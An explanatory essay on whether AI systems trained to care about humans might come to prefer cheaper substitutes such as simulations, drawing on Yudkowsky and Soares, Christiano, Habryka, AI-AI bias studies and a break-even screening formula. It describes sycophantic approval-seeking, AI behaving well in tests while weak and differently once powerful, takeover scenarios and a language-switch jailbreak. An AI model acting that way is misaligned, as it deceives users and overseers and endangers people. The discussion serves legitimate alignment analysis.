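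The question arises because developers train an AI with an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well, instead of writing its goals by hand. If training produced care for humans, that care would be directed at whatever target training happened to produce. Whether an AI would care about humans at all is a separate dispute, and the arguments below mostly start from the premise that it might.

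### Why trained care might attach to a cue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, published online, they compare training to natural selection, which tends to produce simple drives that happen to work. A squirrel hoards nuts without knowing that winter is coming. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. Humans like sugar because sweetness was once a sign of nutritious food, but now that they can manufacture sweet things, the tastiest food is often bad for them.

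Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers are already running into the same problem. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers fit two goals equally well, being helpful and getting approval. Yudkowsky and Soares say that current systems have mostly learned to get approval, and they give flattery as the example. On this view, the user's approval has become a substitute for an improvement in the user's life.

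Flattery shows that training can reward a cue in place of what developers wanted, but not that every trained preference settles on such a cue. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves count human love and friendship among the by-products of natural selection, yet many people who love a friend would not be satisfied with someone who merely resembles that friend.

### People as a means to something else

Some people hope that an AI would keep humans around because they provide something it likes. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying things. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* with the deliberately neutral example of an AI that likes symmetry.

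Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people manufacture symmetrical things such as car wheels, but an AI that valued symmetry and could rearrange matter could make far more symmetrical objects out of the same atoms. Even if its idea of symmetry were so peculiar that only human bodies would satisfy it, the people now alive are not the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical person or breed more symmetrical ones. A free life also takes more resources than keeping a symmetrical body alive requires, so the AI would probably store its humans as densely as it could.

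People have treated farm animals in much the same way. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat bred hens that lay faster and chickens whose breasts grow so large that some cannot walk, and they housed the birds wherever it was cheapest. Several start-ups are now trying to make beef without cows. Any pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about the chickens themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would have to care about people directly to keep them alive and well.

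An AI could choose a substitute it likes less if the substitute uses far fewer resources. Suppose an AI values human-like lives. A free person provides one unit of value and uses 100 units of resources, while a simulated person provides 0.8 units of value and uses one unit of resources.

| Resources the AI spends on this preference | Value if it supports free people | Value if it runs simulations |
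| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 800 |

At any budget, the simulations give the AI 80 times as much value per unit of resources as real people do. Guaranteeing this preference a small share of the AI's resources would therefore not help people, because the whole share would go to simulations. The AI would do better to choose real people only if it valued a simulation at less than a hundredth of a person.

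The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI wants as much of this value as it can get. If it wanted only a fixed number of good lives and had resources to spare, it might choose the best lives instead of those that need the fewest resources, and people would then have to compete on quality. The second is that a simulation counts at all. If the AI wanted the people now alive to get what they want, a simulation would have no value to it, however few resources it used.

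### An AI that cares about people might still change them

The AI in the symmetry example values people, but not for their own sake. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider one that has some regard for people as people. They expect it to have many other preferences too, which would affect how it treated the people it kept.

They compare the AI to human conservationists, who want to preserve nature but might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they had the means. Similarly, an AI could, without being hostile, preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit its other preferences.

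Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could be satisfied in many ways. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold human society to the values of the 2020s, or let people change while steering them towards something it preferred. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because there are so many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They think the right kind of care is a small target that developers in a hurry would probably miss, though not an impossible one.

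The list is more persuasive about how many kinds of care are possible than about how likely each one is. An AI trained on human writing would not pick a meaning of "free people" at random, because that writing is full of evidence about what people count as help and harm. But an AI could understand what people mean by help without wanting to give it, so an argument from training data has to show that the AI would want to help.

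Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, described a more specific kind of substitute in a 2023 discussion on the site. He expected that an AI that gave any consideration to something human-like would use an idealised human as its reference point, and that real people would fall short by its standards. He called this ideal a "superstimuli-human", after the supernormal stimuli that biologists have studied in birds such as the herring gull. He suggested that for a language model it might be a mind far better than any person at producing internet text. He called this example very speculative, and thought he would consider few such beings human.

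Habryka's main reason was that he does not expect the idea of caring about existing creatures to survive much reflection. He compared it to religion. Someone from an earlier age might be dismayed that people today do nothing for the gods in the sky. But this is because many people no longer think the concept of gods describes anything real, not because they have become harsher. An AI that thought long enough about "existing", "weak" or "preferences" might drop those concepts too, without feeling that it had given up any of its values.

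The comparison is weaker than it seems, because people stopped serving the gods after deciding that the gods did not exist, and an AI could hardly discover that people do not exist. It might still conclude that people do not have preferences in any precise sense, or that people alive now deserve no more attention than those who could replace them. Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would reach the second conclusion himself.

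Another participant replied that an AI with anything like kindness would foresee where its reflection was heading and steer it towards a result that was still recognisably kind. Habryka answered that the process would look horrifying to him but not to the AI. He said that many people he knew had reasoned their way to moral views that he found horrifying but that they were content with.

### Actual cows and cow-shaped objects

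The strongest opposition in that discussion came from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety. He compared the way an AI might care about humans to the way people care about cows. If people cared only about how cows look, highly optimised "cow-shaped objects" would satisfy them better than real cows. Christiano thinks people also care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, though they still kill cows because they gain something substantial by it. He argued that an AI could care about existing humans in the same limited way. Even a very small amount of care might be enough for it to spare them, since doing so would take few resources.

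He used "kindness" to mean only caring about whatever weak creatures happen to exist, and he measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weaker creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so that confidence would require a good reason to think an AI will be a million times less kind than humans are.

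Christiano did not find such a reason in how AI systems are made. Developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave in ways that people like. He thought this was at least as likely to produce kindness as natural selection was. He took more seriously the objection that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, which could remove any kindness that got in the way. He replied that this would happen only if kindness made the AI perform worse during training.

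Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought humanity should try hard to avoid one. He disputed the claim that an AI in control would almost certainly care too little about humans to keep them alive.

How people treat animals can also count against Christiano's argument. One participant in a later discussion pointed out that humanity spends far more on farming animals than on protecting them, so a small amount of kindness can easily be outweighed by a stronger preference. Another loathed factory farming and wished living chickens well, but would not mind a future without any chickens. The second example doesn't undermine Christiano's argument, which concerns creatures that already exist. The first is harder to answer because it shows that the strength of competing preferences matters more than the amount of kindness.

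Competition for resources between AIs could also eliminate kindness. AIs that devoted nothing to humans would have a slight advantage, and over many generations of AIs building other AIs, the kind ones might disappear. But selection against kindness would be very weak if it used only a trillionth of an AI's resources, just as selection is weak against a harmless habit in a bird. Kindness would be a larger disadvantage if humans used land or energy that the AIs wanted.

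### Where Christiano and Soares part

Soares replied that people are not kind in the sense that Christiano meant. Soares said he might spend five dollars to satisfy every fish's preferences, but not if the same money could instead help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. His care for the fish is mixed with his other values, so the fish would get something other than what they wanted.

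Soares also thought that "satisfying preferences" could mean too many things. If an AI granted people's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would use them without ruining themselves. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares accepted that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way, but he doubted that an AI would get the way precisely right.

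Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound stranger than it is. Someone who wants to help a creature and finds that it strongly dislikes the proposed help will usually try something else. Most people would ask the creature, learn that it did not want to be killed, and not kill it, without needing a complete theory of what it would want after ideal reflection.

Soares said he was picturing a different kind of failure, in which the creatures might agree to each change as it came and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He suggested that the disagreement depended on whether caring about others in the way people find reasonable is simple, so that many kinds of mind might arrive at it, or is one peculiar arrangement among a great many. Christiano's argument works only if it is fairly simple. Soares found it easier to believe that an AI would grant people's wishes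 within a budget than that it would treat them well by their own standards.

Christiano's picture of kindness deals better with outright replacement than with the slow editing that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. People would refuse to be replaced by simulations, so an AI that asked them and accepted the answer would not replace them. Asking works less well against slow editing, because by the time the AI asks again, it has already changed the people somewhat.

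Soares had mostly expected an AI to kill existing people, but he said the exchange had made him take somewhat more seriously the possibility that it would keep them and warp them. He thought the argument might support at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of that outcome.

Most people, even with unlimited power, would not want to take a friend apart and rebuild them more attractively. Another participant suggested that people are so unwilling to accept substitutes for their friends because they have become good at caring over thousands of years. In this participant's view, they improved because those who were cared for badly could object and be heard. A person could do little to correct a much more powerful AI. If this is right, it matters a great deal how far people can correct an AI's idea of care while they still have some control over it.

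### Language models and text written by language models

There is some evidence about what current AI systems prefer, though it concerns prose and not people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, favour things described by other language models. Each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films had one description by a person and one by each of five language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The same five models then chose between a human description and a machine description of the same item.

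In the product test in the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, researchers asked the model which product it would recommend to a client, not which description was better written. They had first used GPT-4 to reduce each human description to a plain list of features, so that the models could write their own versions from the same facts without seeing the original wording. A model that favoured the machine version was therefore treating a style of writing as evidence about the product.

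All five models favoured the machine-written versions. They chose the products described by GPT-4 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. The human comparison is the weakest part of the study, because the judges were only 13 research assistants, according to Futurism. The judges also slightly preferred machine-written text for papers and films, so the machines may have written better descriptions in those cases. The products are therefore the clearest evidence of a preference that people do not share.

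Some coverage suggested that each model favours its own writing, as in heise online's headline *AI systems prefer their own texts*. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked this against the 21,828 valid choices in the published data. The table gives the average share of choices in which a model preferred the machine-written description to the human one.

| Descriptions | When the model had written it | When another model had written it |
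| --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% |

To see whether such gaps could arise by chance, Żatuchin paired the five choosing models with the five writing models in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the gap each time. For products, 29 of the 120 arrangements produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Across all three sets, the models preferred their own text by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would very probably have detected a preference of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three.

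Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first, or whichever came second. Because the researchers showed every pair in both orders, this tendency moves the results towards 50% and makes any real preference look weaker. Among the runs that recorded the order, position alone decided the choice for 40% of items in the typical run.

Language models may still favour their own text in other tasks. The Smith School of Business (2026) described research on hiring which found that models may favour résumés written by the same model. Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The models favoured their own passages by about 15 points. But a passage written by a model tends to match the answer that model would give anyway, so the result may reflect agreement with the content more than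 a preference for the style.

Familiarity could explain much of this. Żatuchin cites research in which language models gave higher ratings to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. Machine-written text may be more typical of what a model has learned than most human writing. If so, the models' preference is a little like the idealised standard that Habryka described, since the text that suits them best was not written by a person.

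The likeness is limited because choosing a product for a client involves no care for the person who described it, and no model in the study had to choose between a person and a substitute. The product results show that a system trained on a huge amount of human writing can favour text that humans did not write and that human judges like less. For Habryka's guess to be right, the same would have to be true of care for people, where training might work differently. The models were also well behind those in use in 2026, so newer ones may choose differently.

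A closer test would be to give a model a real person to help and an imitation that was easier to please, then measure how much effort it put into each. The result would be hard to interpret if the model recognised the situation as staged. It might neglect a person it took to be fictional and still help a real one, or behave well only because it had noticed the test.

A model that could always tell real people from imitations might still not care about the difference. Like the reed warblers that kept foreign eggs they had apparently recognised, an AI could know it was looking after a substitute and have no reason to stop.

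## What the recognition-error trade-off implies for an AI

An AI has a reason to stop caring for a substitute only if it loses something by continuing. The break-even formula for rejecting eggs gives the loss above which screening is worthwhile, based on how often the checks go wrong. Applying this work on birds to an AI is speculative, and the figures in the worked examples are invented.

Imagine an AI choosing whom to care for from a pool of candidates. Some are human and the rest are substitutes, and the AI can run a check and exclude whatever fails it. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are substitutes. Let *h* be the chance that the check excludes a substitute, and *G* what the AI gains when it does. Let *f* be the chance that the check excludes a real human, and *L* what the AI then loses. Screening is worthwhile when *p* is greater than

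*p*\* = *fL* / (*hG* + *fL*)

A bird's gains and losses were measured in surviving young, but the AI's own values set *G* and *L*, because those values determine what it will do. The people affected might assign very different numbers to both.

### When substitutes cost the AI nothing

If a substitute satisfies the AI exactly as well as a person and uses the same resources, *G* is zero. The formula becomes *fL* / *fL*, so *p*\* is 1, and screening is not worthwhile however common substitutes are. The AI would gain nothing by excluding substitutes and would lose a little whenever it excluded a person by mistake. A better detector would reduce that loss, but even a perfect one would not benefit the AI.

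*G* can also be negative. In the earlier example, a free person gave the AI one unit of value for 100 units of resources, while a simulated person gave 0.8 for one unit. Excluding a simulation frees one unit of resources, which yields only 0.01 units of value when the AI spends it on free people, so *G* = 0.01 − 0.8 = −0.79. By the AI's values, even a perfect detector would do harm each time it excluded a simulation. If the AI used one at all, it would use it to find free people and replace them with simulations. As *If Anyone Builds It* argues, most preferences would have this result.

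### When the AI loses a little by accepting one

Now suppose the AI does want its care to go to real humans, but only slightly. It counts caring for a person as worth 1, and it loses 0.01 when a substitute gets that care instead. It also seldom errs. Its check excludes one human in 10,000 and catches 999 substitutes in 1,000. The break-even share is then

0.0001 / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.0001) = 0.0099

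or about 1%. Above that, the AI screens. Even a weak preference for real people is enough if the detector is good and substitutes are reasonably common.

The formula leaves out the effort of checking. If 2% of candidates are substitutes, screening gains this AI about 0.0001 per candidate on average, a ten-thousandth of what it gets from caring for one person. If each check took more effort than this gain was worth, the AI would skip it and accept everyone.

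### When substitutes are built to pass

A cuckoo's egg is hard to reject when it resembles the host's own, and a good enough imitation of a person would be similarly hard to exclude. Suppose each candidate has a score for how unlike a human it seems, and that the scores average 0 for humans and 2 for imitations, with the same overlap as the egg scores in the earlier example. An AI that excludes every candidate scoring above 2 catches half the imitations and wrongly excludes 2.3% of humans. The table compares this AI with the accurate one for three values of *G*.

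| What the AI gains by excluding a substitute | Break-even share if substitutes are easy to detect | Break-even share if they are built to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 4% |

The AI could choose a different threshold, but none would work well. It could keep catching 999 imitations in 1,000 only if it excluded 86% of humans, or keep excluding only one human in 10,000 if it let through about 96% of imitations. If *G* is 0.01 and imitations make up 1% of candidates, its best threshold catches about one imitation in 6,000, which is close to accepting everyone.

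Detector accuracy therefore affects whether an AI screens only if the AI already cares whether a candidate is an imitation. In the top row it doesn't care, so improving the detector changes nothing. The AI in the bottom row cares a great deal, and screens once imitations exceed 4% of candidates even if its detector is poor.

Some machines can already pass as human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time. A judge who rejected the partner that seemed less human would have rejected the real person in nearly three cases out of four. Participants chose Llama 3.1 with the same instructions 56% of the time, which was not significantly different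 from chance, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA 23% of the time.

Experience may not help much. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a test of the same kind with 284 participants, in which people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better judges. The benchmark reuses 557 pairs of those conversations to test language models as judges. A model reading a transcript cannot ask questions, so the benchmark may understate how well it could judge in a live conversation.

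In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine language models did worse than people at judging whether recorded spoken dialogues involved a machine. The models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for human judges. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models used a very lenient threshold, calling most dialogues human, while one leaned toward calling them machine. Newer models may be better at detecting machines, but they may also be better at imitating people.

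A powerful AI would have more evidence than a conversation provides. It could trace where a candidate came from, and it could hardly be fooled by a simulated person it had made itself. Convincing imitations are therefore mainly a problem when someone else makes them, as cuckoos do, to obtain care meant for others. If the AI makes the substitutes itself, the question is again whether it minds that they are substitutes.

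### Who pays when the check is wrong

At least one developer already sets a threshold by weighing the two errors. In its guidance on how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to assume that a user may be a live human unless the context shows otherwise, reasoning that it is riskier to wrongly assume nobody is there than to wrongly assume somebody is. The formula supports this even for a fairly accurate model. If a model misjudged 5% of humans and 5% of programs, and mistaking a person for a program did 100 times as much harm as the reverse, it should treat every user as a person unless programs made up more than about 84% of its users.

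Anthropic's rule includes the harm to the person, but an AI's own *L* might not. An AI that screened eight billion people and made one mistake in 10,000 would wrongly exclude 800,000 of them. If 5% of all candidates were substitutes, there would be about 420 million substitutes, and the AI would gain about 4.2 million by excluding nearly all of them at 0.01 each. It would lose 0.8 million through its mistakes, so by its own values it would be right to go ahead. The 800,000 people would lose whatever its care was worth to them, possibly their lives.

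An AI that regarded people as interchangeable would lose even less by wrongly rejecting one, since it could care for someone else instead. The break-even share falls as *L* falls, so the AI could be stricter. Strongly insisting on real humans could therefore endanger particular humans, especially unusual ones, because a check based on what people are typically like would exclude them most often. A warbler sometimes throws out its own darkest egg in much the same way.

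Selection limits how readily warblers reject eggs, because a warbler that rejects its own egg loses a descendant. An AI has no such stake in the people it excludes unless its values include what happens to them.

### Did training ever penalise accepting a substitute?

On the lag account, a host lacks a defence because the right mutation never arose or has not had time to spread. Neither reason applies well to AI. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train most modern AI systems, directly changes billions of parameters with each batch of examples. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online material, that gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches than natural selection encodes in genes in a thousand generations.

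An AI could still lack the defence if no training example made it choose between a person and an imitation that took less effort, because an AI that cared about the difference would then score no better than one that did not. It would be like a host that has never met a cuckoo, for which *p* is zero and there is no selection for rejection. The AI would first meet good substitutes after training, with whatever kind of care it happened to have.

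Drives that form early may make this worse. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that gradient descent tends to keep whatever improves behaviour soonest, much as natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts rather than a plan for winter. By the same reasoning, an AI might learn to respond to grateful replies before it could consider whether anyone was behind them.

Developers can correct such a gap far faster than evolution can, by adding examples that penalise acceptance. It is less certain that the correction would last. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares an AI that gains power gradually to a general who receives one new soldier a day. Tests on the general while he is too weak to stage a coup reveal little about what he will do once he could succeed. An AI might likewise refuse simulated people in every test while it cannot make convincing ones, then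 prefer them once it could make billions.

Training of this kind could also have side effects. Anthropic reports that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of itself. In Anthropic's example, a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. An AI trained to exclude anything it could not prove was human might become suspicious of people in general.

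### What the AI learned "human" from

Lotem's misimprinted host errs because the only chick it can learn from is a cuckoo. An AI's idea of a human comes mostly from text that humans wrote, and from whatever its developers add. If they add conversations with simulated users, they reward the AI from the start for looking after substitutes for humans. The AI would then resemble a host whose first clutch held both its own eggs and a cuckoo's, and it might permanently accept both humans and simulated users.

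It would be worse if the examples that shaped the AI's care were nearly all simulated or idealised. The AI's template could then fit substitutes better than it fitted real people. Improving the AI's ability to tell the two apart would not correct this template error. Applying the break-even formula would not stop the AI from excluding real people either, because it would count each exclusion as a correct rejection.

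A language model has a much better chance than a bird of forming an accurate template. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that a dog's genes contain no concept of what people want from a dog, whereas a current language model can list those wants well. The essay also argues that training can connect such knowledge to a model's motives, as when a model recognises a user's irrational belief and gently questions it. The most common failure is flattery, where the model endorses the belief instead.

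Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the gap between understanding and caring. *Deep Differences* compares a language model to a person shut in a box who must predict conversations between aliens. That person could learn to predict what drunk aliens say without getting drunk, and what friendly aliens say without becoming friendly. The greater risk may therefore be that an AI cares about something other than humans, such as whether a user seems pleased, rather than that it misunderstands what humans are.

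A bird that learns only once stays misimprinted, but developers can retrain a model that has learned the wrong thing if they notice the problem and the model does not resist. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight partly because any version of the model could turn out to have harmful values that developers would need to correct.

### Early filters and missing later checks

A host that throws out most cuckoo eggs seldom meets a cuckoo chick, so it gains little from a second defence. The same could be true of an AI behind a good filter. Suppose that 10% of the accounts on a service are programs posing as people, and that a check at sign-up removes 95% of them without excluding any humans. Programs then make up about 0.55% of the users the AI meets. This is below the break-even share of about 1% for the accurate AI described earlier, so that AI would not screen users, although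 it would have done so without the sign-up check.

Relying on the filter is harmless if the AI reassesses the risk each time, because it can start screening when the filter fails, just as reed warblers reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo at the nest. But if training fixed the AI's habits while the filter was working, it may never have learned to screen for itself. The filter would not stop a user from handing an account to a program after signing up, or stop the AI from creating simulated people itself. Developers who wanted the AI to do its own screening would have to train it with the filter switched off.

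### Selection judges the host, but what judges the AI?

Selection can spread a defence against cuckoos among reed warblers if it helps more of their young survive, whether or not the parents dislike cuckoos. Lag is therefore temporary, at least in principle.

An AI that could reflect on its preferences and act without human control would judge its choices by its own values. If it considered a substitute good enough, accepting it would not be a mistake by those values. The AI might then keep accepting substitutes forever, with no pressure to change.

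During training, however, there is an outside judge, because the developers choose what to reward. They can give *G* a positive value in the training score even if the AI has no such preference. They need the AI to adopt the preference as its own, not merely behave well while they are scoring it. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, notes that developers who want a different goal can "just change the loss function", meaning the score that training tries to improve. But dynomight worries that a kind of cultural evolution could later undo this. If AI systems exchanged ideas, the ideas that spread best might be those that encouraged copying themselves to more computers.

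Reflection could also weaken a preference that training had instilled. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even if an AI came to like free people getting what they want, they mostly do not expect that preference to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. They think a better target would be indirect, pointing the AI at humanity in particular and at whatever humans are trying to do. An AI with that aim would have a large *G*, since a substitute would not be one of those humans. They consider giving an AI this aim far beyond current methods, and think it matters more that an AI should let people correct it.

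People show that a product of selection can have a large *G* for some things and almost none for others. A reader replying to dynomight observed that most people would happily eat a sweet with no calories but would be horrified to raise an imitation child. Their resistance to substitutes is not complete, however. dynomight scored modern people on how well they still pursue seven goals that would have helped their ancestors reproduce. The average was about 8 out of 10. The lowest score, 6, was for keeping friends and family close, partly because television and other substitutes compete with company. dynomight says the scores are guesses, but they suggest that people can drift towards a substitute even when they reject it in principle.

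### Objections to using evolution as a model of training

All these comparisons assume that natural selection and AI training are similar in some way, which several writers dispute. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that evolution works on two levels and training does not. Evolution changes genes slightly once a generation, while each brain learns for a lifetime and then dies. If a human brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. People who use contraception grew up and learned in the modern world, rather than being "trained" in the ancestral one and then released into the modern one. On this view, their indifference to spreading their genes is no evidence about how an AI will behave after training.

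The objection weakens the parallel with lag more than the parallel with misimprinting, because lag concerns change across generations. A host that learns to recognize its eggs or chicks from those in its first nest is a single learner working from examples. The essay describes learning within a lifetime as a much more informative comparison.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that selection favours particular traits, and that these change with the environment. Peppered moths in England became darker when soot blackened the cities, then lighter again when the air cleared. Developers can instead reward the same thing throughout training, so an AI should be more likely to go on doing it. The essay also argues that people still largely pursue what selection favoured in them, such as looking after their children.

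A reed warbler fits that description uncomfortably well, because selection favoured warblers that fed whatever begged in their nests, and they still do so when it is a cuckoo. A constant target would help only if it distinguished people from substitutes for them. If developers consistently rewarded signs of a satisfied user, an AI could act as it was trained to and still prefer a substitute that produced more of those signs than a person did.

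*Selective breeding* proposes dogs as a better model because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and what to reward. After about ten thousand years beside people, dogs have lower stress hormone levels than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay finds this encouraging but doubts that superintelligent dogs would necessarily be safe, because they might replace humans with ideal "owner-shaped companions" that played with the dogs more and loved them better. Breeders can therefore reward affection for people for thousands of years without testing whether it would last if a better owner appeared. However, the essay also argues that breeders making dogs more intelligent would have time to breed them for sounder goals.

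The 2026 essay *The evolution argument sucks* objects that evolution has no goals to fail at, and that it shapes bodies and brains only through genes, which could hardly specify an abstract aim. Training adjusts the artificial "brain" directly, so evolution's failure to instill such an aim is weak evidence that training will fail. The essay concedes only that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from what the process selected for, and argues that direct evidence from AI systems now outweighs any such analogy. Commenters replied that gradient descent has no goals either, and that the underlying argument does not need evolution. We can't tell from a good training score how the system achieved it, so we can't be sure how the system will behave in new conditions.

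*A reply to MacAskill* gives a fuller version of the argument that doesn't rely on evolution. Training for success tends to produce many internal drives that happen to balance where the score is high. Existing systems show signs of such drives, and developers tend to suppress the symptoms without understanding the causes. For example, one AI's safeguards held until users switched to Portuguese. MacAskill's side stresses that developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI in many environments. *A reply to MacAskill* accepts that developers have tools evolution lacked, but doubts these will be enough if companies race to build superintelligence.

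The differences do not all favour AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Deep Differences* that natural selection produced real friendship partly because genes had to build a whole brain from about 750 megabytes of information, and making people who truly cared was a simple way to make people who seemed to care. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it may produce the appearance of care without the care itself. It could also store an idea of a real person far more detailed than any bird's template. Studies of birds cannot show which of these training produces, because that is a question about AI systems.

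The break-even formula does not depend on how an agent came to have its values. It also applies to a cashier deciding whether to check banknotes for forgeries. The cashier checks because the shop loses money on a forged note, and would have no reason to check if the bank accepted forgeries at full value.
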